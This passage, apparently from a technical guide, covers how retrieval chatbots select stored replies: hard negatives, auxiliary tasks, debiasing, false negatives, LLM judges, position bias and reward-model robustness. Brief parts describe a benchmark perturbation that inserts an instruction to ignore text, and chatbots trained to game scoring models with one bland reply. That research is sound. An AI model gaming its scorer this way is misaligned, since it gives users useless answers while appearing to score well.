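The GPT-3 replies were almost as useful as the human-written ones. This could be partly because GPT-3 imitated the style of the DailyDialog++ annotators, who also wrote the test. But the method also helped on PersonaChat, where the hard wrong candidate was an utterance copied from the context. The selector ranked the right reply first in 68.4% of cases, up from 31.6%, although the examples in the prompts came from DailyDialog++.

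Nine human-annotated contexts worked almost as well as 9,259 on the adversarial test, where the score fell only from 94.1% to 93.8%. The score on the random test fell further, from 87.7% to 84.3%. Adding GPT-3's own replies to the nine examples lowered the adversarial score to 89.9%, so a few checked examples seem better than many unchecked ones.

In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write both good and flawed replies for two other conversation sets, at a cost of about $1,000. Annotators checked 1,200 of the replies and found over 98% suitable. The prompt asked for flawed replies that share words with the context but are irrelevant. For example, after a speaker calls *Black Panther* one of the best movies of 2018, the flawed reply is about one of the best pizzas the other speaker had that year. A selector that learns to reject such replies may still accept one that is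 on topic but contradicts itself, such as "Yes, it was terrible."

The instruction therefore matters as much as the model. A team can ask the model for a fault found in the team's own logs, such as a fluent reply that denies something the customer has just said, and include checked examples of it.

Zhao and colleagues also report accuracy separately for good and flawed replies. After training on DailyDialog++, a model with 66 million parameters, smaller than BERT, accepted 91.8% of the dataset's good replies and rejected 90.3% of its flawed ones. Reporting both figures is good practice because a selector could reach a high rejection rate by scoring every reply low.

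### Practising on the order of utterances

Auxiliary tasks use the recorded conversations in a different way. Whang and colleagues take five consecutive utterances and create three exercises from them:

| Task | Change to the conversation | What the model must find |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Remove one utterance | The place where it belongs |
| Deletion | Add an utterance from another conversation | The one that does not belong |
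| Search | Shuffle all the utterances except the last | The one that came just before the last |

The correct answers are known from the original conversation, so nobody has to label anything. The model learns these tasks alongside response selection, and training minimises the equally weighted sum of the four losses. The trained selector runs as before, at the same speed.

Insertion and search are hard to solve by matching topics because all the utterances come from one conversation. In a conversation about a bus tour, for example, "Two thousand dollars" belongs after the question about the price, but all the other utterances are about the same tour.

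With these tasks, average R10@1 rose from 25.9% to 37.7% on the copied-utterance test and from 84.2% to 86.2% on the clean test. The selectors also handled copies better as training went on, whereas the ordinary selectors tended to get worse. But even the best of the four selectors reached only 43.7% on the copied-utterance test, less than the 50% expected from choosing at random between the right reply and the copy.

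Of the three tasks, deletion improved the clean score most. Used alone with ELECTRA, it raised the Ubuntu score from 82.6% to 84.8%, while insertion raised it to 83.6%, search to 83.4% and all three together to 85.4%. Dropping the other two tasks on that basis would be risky. The deletion task adds an utterance from a random conversation, which the model can often spot by its topic, and a clean test measures that same skill. Insertion and search may matter more against flawed candidates, but Whang and colleagues compared the tasks only on the clean test.

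### Taking the shortcut out of the loss

Debiasing changes how much the selector learns from each example, without changing the training data. Kakao used a method called DRiFt. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) introduced it for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. These models learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, so they may decide that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats".

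In *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model*, Han and colleagues adapt DRiFt to response selection in two steps. They first train a very small model on word overlap alone. Its input is four Jaccard scores, which compare the reply with the whole context and with the last message under each of two ways of splitting Korean text into units. They then freeze this model and train the main selector, a BERT cross-encoder, on the two models' combined prediction.

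Let y be the correct label of a pair, either "right" or "wrong". If the small model gives that label probability p_b(y) and the main selector gives it p_d(y), the combined probability is

$$p_a(y) = \frac{p_b(y)\,p_d(y)}{\sum_{l} p_b(l)\,p_d(l)}$$

where the sum covers both labels. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$L = -\log p_a(y) = \log \sum_{l} p_b(l)\,p_d(l) - \log p_d(y) - \log p_b(y)$$

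The first term grows when both models favour the same label, so it penalises the selector for repeating what word overlap already predicts. The second is the main selector's ordinary loss, and the third is constant because the small model is frozen.

A calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the main selector is undecided and gives each label a probability of 0.5. How strongly training then adjusts its score is proportional to 1 − p_a(y):

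| Training pair | Small model's probability for the correct label | Loss | Strength of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reply that shares many words | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Reply whose overlap gives no clue | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Wrong reply that shares many words | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

In ordinary training, the strength would be 0.5 in all three cases. DRiFt makes the selector learn nine times as much from the misleading pair as from the easy one. The deployed chatbot uses only the main selector, without the small model, so the selector has to judge replies without the overlap score.

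Debiasing can only emphasise examples already in the training data. Kakao's training negatives were random, so few of them shared many words with the context, and hardly any would have contained a reversed negation. This probably limits what debiasing can achieve by itself. Combining it with hard negatives seems promising, but Han and colleagues did not try that. The small model also does not represent meaning, so it cannot detect when a selector matches topics rather than words.

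Recent work on reward models uses a similar idea. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so it does much the same job as a selector. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training on pairs of answers that a language model helps to create. The label gives the better answer when the two differ in something that matters, and is a tie when the differences should not matter. For instance, two answers to one question are labeled a tie when paired with an unrelated question, because both are equally useless there even if one has neat bullet points. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to make reward models rely less on features such as length and style.

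The two kinds of pairs correspond closely to the edits in a perturbation test. An edit that breaks a reply's meaning produces a pair with a better and a worse reply, while an edit that preserves the meaning produces a tied pair. A team could train on both, though nobody appears to have tried tied pairs on a dialogue selector.

### Do the gains reach live use?

Han and colleagues tested debiasing and the auxiliary tasks separately and together, again averaging ten training runs:

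| Training | Clean test | Adversarial test | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.4% | 39.4% | 36.2% |
| Debiasing | 85.4% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Auxiliary tasks | 87.5% | 42.9% | 38.8% |
| Both | 87.0% | 47.2% | 40.4% |

Debiasing added 4.1 points on the adversarial test but only 0.3 on the live one, which is too little to distinguish from variation between training runs. The auxiliary tasks added 3.5 points on the adversarial test and 2.6 on the live one, and both remedies together added 7.8 and 4.2. A team that chose one remedy by its adversarial score would have picked debiasing, even though the auxiliary tasks helped more on live candidates.

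Han and colleagues see these results as support for their view that robustness to adversarial cases matters in use, but four models are too few to establish that. The adversarial scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the live scores, but the clean scores also have a correlation of 0.71 with them. With four models, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The four are also versions of one BERT selector with two options switched on or off, so they provide little evidence about other remedies or models. The live test was also used to pick the saved versions, so a fresh set of live candidates might give different gains.

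What the four models do show is that an adversarial gain need not carry over in full. The breakdown by error type suggests one reason:

| Error type | Debiasing | Auxiliary tasks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +13.3 | +13.3 | +27.1 |
| Subject and object | +1.2 | +6.2 | +8.9 |
| Tense | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.1 |
| Negation | +4.5 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| Lexical contradiction | +2.8 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
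| Topic | +1.1 | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Interrogative word | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

Repetition, which a simple rule can handle, accounts for about 4.9 of the 7.8 points gained with both remedies. On the other six types, the average rises only from about 45% to 49%. With both remedies, the selector still prefers the reply with the wrong negation in more than 60% of cases.

The evidence for harder negatives on realistic candidates is somewhat better. In *Logic Unveils Truth, While Disguise Obscures It*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared six ways of choosing negatives on Ubuntu and on Douban, whose test candidates come from a search engine. On Douban, BERT's P@1 was 45.4% with random negatives, 48.1% with mask-and-fill and 50.2% with their own method, TRIGGER. On Ubuntu, R10@1 rose only from 80.8% with random negatives to 81.6% with mask-and-fill and 81.9% with TRIGGER, so a team testing only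 on this clean benchmark would have seen little benefit from harder negatives.

Labelling live candidates produced the largest gain on them, 14 points in the Alexa study by Hedayatnia and colleagues. That training set was large, with roughly 8,000 turns that had at least one acceptable candidate.

Gupta and colleagues also compared their selectors' scores with human ratings of 1,500 replies, most of them written by generative models. Training with random negatives gave a rank correlation of 0.31, mask-and-fill 0.36, human-written negatives 0.37, token substitution 0.39 and the keyword-guided method 0.40. Token substitution was second best here but worst on the adversarial test. They suggest that real model output contains more contradictions and factual inconsistencies than the adversarial test does. The order is uncertain because the differences are small and only 100 of the rated replies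 came from a retrieval model, but the result is another reason not to choose a remedy by its score on one adversarial test.

### Good replies labelled wrong

Hard negatives resemble correct replies, so they are more likely than random negatives to be acceptable themselves. Fu and colleagues had five annotators judge negatives for 200 Douban contexts, five from each method. About 3.3% of the random negatives were acceptable, compared with 5.6% for mask-and-fill and about 7% for four methods that choose harder negatives. If each context has five negatives and the errors are independent, about 30% of contexts would contain at least one false negative at a 7% error rate, compared with about 15% at 3.3%.

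When a selector is trained to classify each pair as right or wrong, false negatives lower the probability it gives to acceptable replies. Suppose that "Thanks, I'll try that" fits a certain kind of support conversation, and that the training data contains 100 such pairs labelled right and 25 labelled wrong. The average loss is lowest when the selector gives the reply a probability of 100/125, or 0.8. If the number of false negatives rises to 100, the probability that minimizes the loss falls to 0.5, although the reply is acceptable every time.

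Hard negatives also have more influence on training. A reply that the selector scores at 0.9 but that is mislabelled "wrong" changes the score about 90 times as strongly as a random negative scored at 0.01. Debiasing may make this worse, because it gives extra weight to replies that share many words with the context but are labelled "wrong", and some of those labels will be mistakes.

Such errors can outweigh the benefit of harder negatives. Penha and Hauff (2022), in *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*, trained bi-encoders to search a whole store of replies, and measured how often the recorded reply was among the top ten:

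| Source of the negatives | MANtIS | MSDialog | Ubuntu (DSTC8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.7% | 38.7% | 12.8% |
| Keyword search, top results | 27.1% | 31.6% | 8.7% |
| Bi-encoder search, top results | 14.6% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| Bi-encoder search, lower-ranked results | 31.6% | 39.7% | 10.7% |

Models trained on negatives from a better search method usually performed worse. Penha and Hauff judged 270 negatives by hand, 90 from each source, and found no acceptable replies among the random ones, 6 among those from keyword search and 30 among those from the bi-encoder. The negatives came from only nine contexts, so these rates are rough, but the trend is clear. Taking negatives from further down the search results, such as ranks 91 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, recovered most or all of the lost performance.

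Training on negatives written by two chatbot models worked worse than training on random ones on two of the three datasets. Unlike the methods of Gupta and Lee, this method used models trained to write good replies, so many of the negatives may have been acceptable replies.

Penha and Hauff (2023) returned to the question in *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize to the Retrieval* and concluded that hard negatives do beat random ones for dialogue, so the 2022 result is not a general case against them. Both studies also concern the search step, which finds a good reply among thousands, so hard negatives may harm a selector less.

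Newer methods remove false negatives better than skipping the top results does. TRIGGER, the method of Fu and colleagues, assigns each utterance several labels learned from the data, meant to capture features such as topic and emotion. Replies that share many labels with the right one are more likely to be acceptable, so training avoids using them as negatives at first. A second model then adjusts the choice of negatives as the selector improves.

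Large language models can also check the labels directly. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in training data for document search, and the more accurate GPT-4o to confirm them. More than half of the training questions in MS MARCO, a widely used collection, had at least one. Relabelling these passages as right worked better than deleting them. On seven test sets from outside the training data, a BERT-sized model's search quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.425 with the original training data, 0.423 after removing every affected question, 0.431 after deleting only the mislabelled passages, and 0.445 after relabelling them. A reranker, which does the same job as a selector, also improved.

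Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, do this with open models. A model copies the part of each passage that helps answer the question, then ranks these extracts. If a passage labelled as a negative ranks above the recorded answer, the method relabels it as a positive. If it ranks below, the method removes it from the training data when it contains part of an answer and keeps it as a negative when it contains none. Relabelling and filtering together worked better than either alone.

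The filtering rule would be risky for a chatbot. The reply "Yes, you can claim a refund because your train was not late" contains what looks like an answer, so the rule might delete it as ambiguous, but a selector needs negatives like this. The checking model should instead judge whether the whole reply fits the whole conversation, and people should review a sample of its decisions.

Besides introducing false negatives, these remedies can lower scores on clean tests. Debiasing lowered the score on Kakao's clean test by one point. He and colleagues expect such a drop because the method is not designed to maximize performance on data like the training set and learns less from easy examples. Training with GPT-3's negatives did not lower BERT's score on the random test of DailyDialog++, but it lowered ELECTRA's by two points and reduced the PersonaChat score from 81.5% to 77.4%. The auxiliary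 tasks raised clean scores in both studies.

Losing a point or two on a clean test matters little if the live results improve. The loss matters more if the search step returns many irrelevant replies, as a keyword search may do, because the selector still has to reject those. Keeping some random negatives in every training batch, as Gupta and Lee both did, is a sensible precaution.

A more worrying cost is that the selector can reject good replies that are indirect. Gupta and colleagues found that the selectors they compared gave low scores to replies such as "It is supposed to rain this week" after an invitation to a concert. Clean and adversarial tests may contain few such replies, so a team should include some when checking how often the selector rejects acceptable candidates.

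### Choosing a remedy

The annotators' notes from the live test are the best starting point, because the remedies help with different faults:

| Most common fault in the live test | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Exact repeats of earlier messages | A rule that removes them, with exceptions for repeated questions |
| Confused speakers or wrong tenses | Auxiliary tasks |
| Reversed negations and other contradictions | Hard negatives that contain these faults |
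| Good replies with low scores | A search for false negatives in the training data |

If the faults are mixed, the auxiliary tasks are a reasonable first step. They need no labels, did not lower the clean score, and showed the clearer gain of the two remedies in the Kakao live test. Hard negatives take more work but can target a particular fault. The best ones are probably wrong candidates that annotators have already marked in live pools, supplemented by replies that a language model writes to specification. Debiasing makes most sense as an addition to the auxiliary tasks, since it gained 1.6 points on the live test when combined with them and almost nothing alone.

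The comparison should use live pools that were not used to train a model or choose between its saved versions. Each option also needs several training runs. In the Kakao experiments, live scores typically varied by 0.6 to 0.9 points from run to run, so two single runs would have to differ by about two points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

This choice may need to be revisited when the store of replies changes. *RePlay* (2026) describes a voice system that selects pre-recorded lines and was trained on synthetic conversations. It could use new lines without retraining if they served a purpose covered in its training, but additional data helped when the purpose was new. A shop that rewords its delivery messages may therefore only need to repeat its tests, but if it starts selling insurance, it should expect to collect new negatives and train again.

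## Using a large language model to choose the reply

Small selectors rely on shared words largely because their training used random negatives. A large language model learns from a much wider range of text, so it should be less likely to learn that shortcut. The limited evidence suggests it rejects many of the flawed candidates that mislead a small selector. But it can be sensitive to the order and number of the candidates, and it is slower.

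A large language model's weaknesses depend on how it is used to choose the reply. It can pick one reply from a numbered list, judge the candidates one at a time, or rank drafts as a *reward model*, a model that predicts which answer people would prefer.

### Picking from a numbered list

The simplest method is to give the model the conversation and a numbered list of candidate replies, and ask for the number of the best one. The chatbot then sends the stored text with that number, so the model cannot alter the approved wording.

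Ohnaka and colleagues compared this method with a purpose-built selector for a voice assistant that plays a short reply such as "I see" while it prepares the main one. The language model was Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. Its prompt contained up to eight recent utterances, the candidate replies and two worked examples. The test had 14,446 events from everyday Japanese conversations. A choice counted as correct only if its text matched what the person had said.

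| Type of reply | Random pick | Language model | Purpose-built selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a full turn | 0.54% | 1.62% | 4.52% |
| Brief sign of listening | 8.39% | 9.55% | 19.51% |
| All | 6.41% | 7.55% | 15.72% |

All the scores are low, partly because several short replies would fit at most points in a conversation. The selector had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection of conversations and worked from the audio, whereas the language model received only text.

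Compared with chance, the language model did better than the table suggests. Its list had no duplicates and contained between 23 and 488 texts, so a random pick from it would be right at most 4.3% of the time, and about 0.5% of the time with a list of average length. The table's 6.41% chance rate must therefore be for picking a random recording, which favours common replies because they have more recordings. Always playing the speaker's most common reply should do at least as well, and perhaps much better. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so it is hard to tell how much either system's score depends on using the conversation.

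Ohnaka and colleagues noticed that the language model tended to choose candidates near the beginning of the list, and suggested that this may have hurt its accuracy when the list was long. They did not test this explanation by shuffling the list, but other studies make it plausible.

### Long lists

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists with exactly one right option and varied the length:

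| Model | Task | 5 options | 160 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Medical diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | Finding a relevant passage | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finding a relevant passage | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Finding a relevant passage | 88.0% | 28.7% |

With 640 options, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 49.0%. The right answers were spread evenly over the lists, but the open models tended to choose early options. On the diagnosis task with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, and Qwen3-30B made 46%.

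The length of the prompt explains only part of this, and having more options to compare seems to be difficult in itself. On the passage task, Llama-3.1-8B lost 33 points when the number of options rose from 5 to 160, but none when Lin and colleagues added about 7,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of irrelevant text. On the diagnosis task, adding irrelevant text lowered its score by 8.5 points.

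Two simple remedies each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points when it had 160 options to choose from. One splits the options into small groups and compares the winners, and the other combines the model's choices from several shuffled lists. Both need extra calls to the model.

### The order of the options

*Decision models*, a recent kind of model, take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including OpenAI's Decisions API. For each question, they tried as many orders of the options as there were options, so that each option appeared once in every position. They counted a question towards worst-case accuracy only if the model answered it correctly in every order.

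When the task was to identify what a user wanted, the Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151. This sounds alarming, but the test also became much stricter, because the model had to be right in 151 orders instead of 4. The table shows what would happen if a model's error rate per order stayed the same and the errors were independent:

| Model | Kept with 4 options | Longer list | Expected at the same error rate | Observed |
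|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Decisions API | 97.8% | 151 options | 33% | 44.2% |
| Intern-Decision 4B | 96.8% | 60 options | 53% | 7.5% |

The stricter test alone could therefore explain the API's entire fall. The API fell less than the calculation predicts, perhaps because real errors cluster on the harder questions, so these figures do not show whether its error rate per order rose. Intern-Decision 4B clearly became less stable as the list grew.

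A chatbot shows the model each list once, in one order, so the *flip rate* (the share of pairs of orders that lead to different choices) is a better guide than worst-case accuracy to what its users would experience.

Larger models can be quite stable on short lists. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B, a larger model from the same family as the one in the spoken-reply study, changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of items when the order of the three to five options was rotated. The three test sets were small, with 58 to 106 items each.

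In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer through all four positions in exam questions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The gap, averaged over four English prompt styles, was 20.7 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

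Two of their other findings may help explain the spoken-reply result, since that prompt was in Japanese and contained worked examples. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 5.1 points in English and 19.9 in Japanese. When it had to answer directly in English, adding five worked examples widened its gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Larger models' gaps can also widen outside English, as GPT-5.2's did, from 3.6 points in English to 20.8 in Chinese.

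The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested open models from 2024 on exam questions with up to ten options. Reordering the options changed a model's accuracy by 4 to 13.5 points, and rewording the instruction changed it by 1.3 to 15.2. In repeated runs with some randomness switched on, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by only 2.3 points, but two runs gave the same answer to a question only 54% of the time. A team should therefore switch the randomness off, and should repeat its tests whenever it edits the prompt.

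Liu and colleagues compared eight remedies for order sensitivity. Shuffling the options during training had little effect. The best remedy was *tree attention*, which lets the model relate each option to the question but not to the other options, so their order cannot matter. Adding it to an existing model without retraining lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Tree attention works much like a cross-encoder, except that the model processes the question only once for all the options. It requires access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a model over the internet cannot add it.

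Encoding the options separately from the question, as a bi-encoder does, also removed the effect of order but lowered accuracy substantially.

### Judging one reply at a time

A judge that sees the conversation and a single candidate cannot favour the top of a list. Zhao and colleagues tested several language models this way on the good and flawed replies in DailyDialog++. They compared them with their small model, which had trained on the same dataset:

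| Judge | Good replies accepted | Flawed replies rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3 | 80.8% | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Small trained model | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

Although the small model has the best overall accuracy, GPT-4 would usually be a better judge for a chatbot because it is stricter and a chatbot needs only one good reply. If a pool contained three acceptable replies and seven flawed ones, GPT-4 would at these rates accept 2.4 good replies and 0.2 flawed ones on average, so about 93% of the replies it accepted would be good. The small model would accept 2.8 good replies and 0.7 flawed ones, or about 80% good. GPT-4's strictness is a disadvantage when the pool has only one acceptable reply, because it would reject that reply 20% of the time, compared with 8% for the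 small model.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and current models may well do better. Many of the flawed replies in DailyDialog++ are fairly easy to reject, so a high rejection rate on them is weak evidence that a judge would detect a reversed negation.

### Combining a judge with a small model

Zhao and colleagues' own method, DRE, uses both kinds of model:

1. The small model measures how close the reply is to the context and estimates the probability that it is a good one.
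2. The language model sees these figures in its prompt. It returns a score for the reply and a number for how much the figures influenced it.
3. A formula then raises or lowers the language model's score according to the small model's figures.

The table gives the correlation with human ratings on DailyDialog++, where the small model alone achieved 0.728:

| Language model | Alone | With DRE |
|---|---|---|
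| GPT-3.5 | 0.448 | 0.744 |
| Gemini | 0.615 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3 | 0.670 | 0.753 |

DRE is much better than any of the language models alone but only slightly better than the small model, which accounts for most of DRE's performance. Showing the small model's figures to Claude 3 without the adjustment in the third step lowered its correlation to 0.617.

The gain also depends on suitable training data. When the small model was trained on DailyDialog++ but the test used PersonaChat, DRE raised the correlation of three open language models by only 0.005, 0.035 and 0.084. A team with few labelled conversations of its own can therefore expect a smaller gain.

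### Earlier automatic judges

Automatic judges of dialogue have failed badly in the past. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to get the highest possible score from each of several models that rate replies. It often learned to give the same reply to everything. Sinha and colleagues' scorer, MAUDE, gave an average of 0.985 to "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" regardless of the conversation, compared with 0.898 for replies written by people. Copying the context scored 0.921. Another scorer rated a string of swear words and exclamation marks above human replies.

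Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models lowered their rating when a good reply was changed to a contradictory one. ChatGPT lowered its rating by a clear margin in 10.2% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 52.9%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures can't be used to assess current models as judges.

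The prompt in the 2023 test asked how relevant the reply was. A contradictory reply can still be relevant, so a high rating was not necessarily a mistake. A model judging stored replies should be asked about the fault itself, such as "Does this reply contradict anything the customer has said?"

### Ranking drafts with a reward model

Some chatbots write several drafts with a language model and send the one a reward model scores highest. A team could also use a reward model to score stored replies.

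In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether small changes of wording upset reward models. They started from an existing benchmark, RewardBench, in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50%. They then applied 28 transformations of three kinds:

- **Controlled** changes follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding a made-up web address.
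- **Naturalistic** changes imitate ordinary variation, and include paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Domain-specific** changes apply to code, mathematics or safety questions, such as renaming the variables in a program.

Most of the changes affect both answers equally. Quotation marks may make an answer slightly worse, but they should not make the worse answer better than the other one. The benchmark therefore compares rankings instead of raw scores. If x is the prompt, y₊ the better answer and y₋ the worse one, and a tilde marks the changed text, the fall in ranking accuracy is

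$$\text{fall} = P\big(s(x, y_+) > s(x, y_-)\big) - P\big(s(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_+) > s(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_-)\big)$$

where P is the share of items for which the inequality holds. Both shares cover only the items to which the change applies.

The ten reward models were among the best available in December 2024. These are some of the results:

| Change | Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
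| Typos in 30% of words, using neighbouring keys | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 59% |
| Better answer copied into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Prompt written in a simple letter cipher | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
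| Correct code marked "bad" and wrong code marked "good" | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 22% |

In the last three rows, the change made the reward model do worse than guessing, so it usually scored the worse answer higher. The code example is the clearest case of a shortcut, because the words "bad" and "good" in the comments affected the model's scores more than the code did, even though comments don't change what a program does.

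Such extreme cases would seldom occur in customer service, but paraphrases would. Most of the ten reward models lost between 8 and 16 points on them. Faulty paraphrases may explain some of that loss, because a language model wrote them and the researchers checked only a few by hand.

Among seven of the reward models, the originally most accurate one also lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations, so a team choosing a model from the RewardBench ranking could easily pick the wrong one.

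### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. If s* is the human rating of answer y and ỹ is the paraphrase, the loss for one answer is

$$L = \big(s(x, y) - s^*\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(s(x, y) - s(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term, weighted by α (10 in the main experiments), grows when the two scores differ.

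| RewardBench subset | Ordinary training: original text | Ordinary training: changed text | With paraphrase term: original text | With paraphrase term: changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat, harder items | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On the harder chat items, the fall in accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. But about half of this came from lower accuracy on the original text, and accuracy on the changed text rose by only 3.6 points. On the safety items, accuracy was lower on both versions. A team should therefore look at accuracy after the change as well as the size of the fall.

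The benefit extended to changes that the training did not include, such as quotation marks and typos. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a language model judge preferred the new model's choice in up to 59% of cases.

None of the changes in this benchmark should affect the ranking, so the results cannot show whether the reward model has become over-stable, meaning that it also ignores changes that matter. The paraphrase term could encourage this, because it rewards similar scores for similar texts, and "your train was late" is very similar to "your train was not late". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* is more balanced because its training data also includes pairs whose differences should change the score.

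*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models share the position bias of other language models. It tested several on multiple-choice questions, and the accuracy of every one depended on where the right answer appeared in the list. Most favoured the first option over the last, while one based on the older DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last. Removing the part of a model's internal representation that encodes position reduced the bias in many cases but did not eliminate it.

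### Cost and delay

Speed is the main reason to keep a small selector. Ohnaka and colleagues timed both of their systems on a laptop:

| Candidates | Purpose-built selector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 ms | 249 ms |
| 100 | 0.03 ms | 718 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.03 ms | 57 s |
| 10,000 | 0.08 ms | Out of memory |

The selector's times cover only the comparison with the stored replies. The model that follows the conversation takes another 9 ms per update, but the voice system needs that model anyway to decide when to speak. A data centre would run the language model much faster, but a quarter of a second is a serious delay for a reply meant to fill a pause. Few people would notice it in a text chat.

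Reasoning before answering nearly removes position bias but adds more delay. Zhao and colleagues found that, on a single graphics card, two ordinary language models with about 70 billion parameters took around a minute to judge a reply, while a reasoning model of similar size took about three minutes.

Judging candidates separately also means processing the conversation again for each one. With a 300-token conversation and ten 20-token candidates, putting all the candidates in one prompt takes 500 tokens, while judging them separately takes 3,200. Some systems can store the processed conversation and reuse it, which avoids most of the repetition.

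### A small model that shortlists and a large one that checks

A mixed design uses the large model only where it helps most:

1. The search step finds a hundred or so candidates.
2. The small selector scores them and keeps the best three to five.
3. The language model judges each of these against the whole conversation, with questions about specific faults.
4. The chatbot sends the highest-ranked reply that passes, using the stored text.

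With the token counts above, checking three candidates takes 960 tokens instead of 3,200. The short list also keeps the input well below the lengths at which Lin and colleagues found large losses.

The language model cannot choose a reply that the small selector has already dropped, so the shortlist must be long enough to include a good one. In the copied-utterance test, BERT seldom ranked the right reply first, but it placed it in the top two in at least 77% of cases. A checker that could recognise the copy would have corrected most of these cases. A real pool may contain several flawed candidates, so it may need a longer shortlist. A team can find the right length by measuring how often the top three, five or ten candidates in its labelled live pools include an acceptable reply.

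Liu and colleagues tested a related design, in which the model first scores each reply alone and then compares the best ones in several orders. With five replies on the shortlist, this takes six passes, and they found it slow. Judging each reply separately avoids the need for different orders but doesn't directly compare two acceptable replies. The chatbot can use the small selector's ranking to choose between them.

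### Which tests still apply

The live test applies to all three uses, with its result reported beside the random-pick rate. The perturbation tests also apply, but the pass rule changes when the model gives no scores. For a meaning-breaking edit, a model that picks from a list passes if it chooses the original reply when the list contains both versions. A judge that answers yes or no passes if it accepts the original and rejects the edited version.

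| Test | Picking from a list | Judging one at a time | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes, including real drafts |
| Meaning-preserving and meaning-breaking edits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same candidates in a different order | Yes | No | Only if the prompt lists them |
| Same candidates in a longer list | Yes | No | Only if the prompt lists them |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses one |
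| Good but indirect replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One bland reply added to every pool | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last test follows from Deriu and colleagues' findings. If a model often chooses "I hope it works out for you" over an acceptable specific reply, it favors a pleasant tone over a useful answer. For a mixed design, a team should run the tests on the small selector, the language model and the whole system, since improving one part may not change the reply users receive.

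## When to withhold a stored reply

Ranking always puts one candidate first, even when every candidate is wrong, as in a third of Wu and colleagues' contexts and about 18% of the Alexa test turns. The alternative is *abstention*, in which the chatbot sends no stored reply and instead asks the user a question, hands over to a person or uses another system.

The selector's probabilities may not show when to withhold a reply. Many selectors convert their scores into probabilities that sum to 100% across the pool, so each probability only shows how a candidate compares with the others. If three replies score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79%. It also gets 79% if they score −8, −10 and −10, although such low scores may mean that none of the replies fits.

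### The abstention rule

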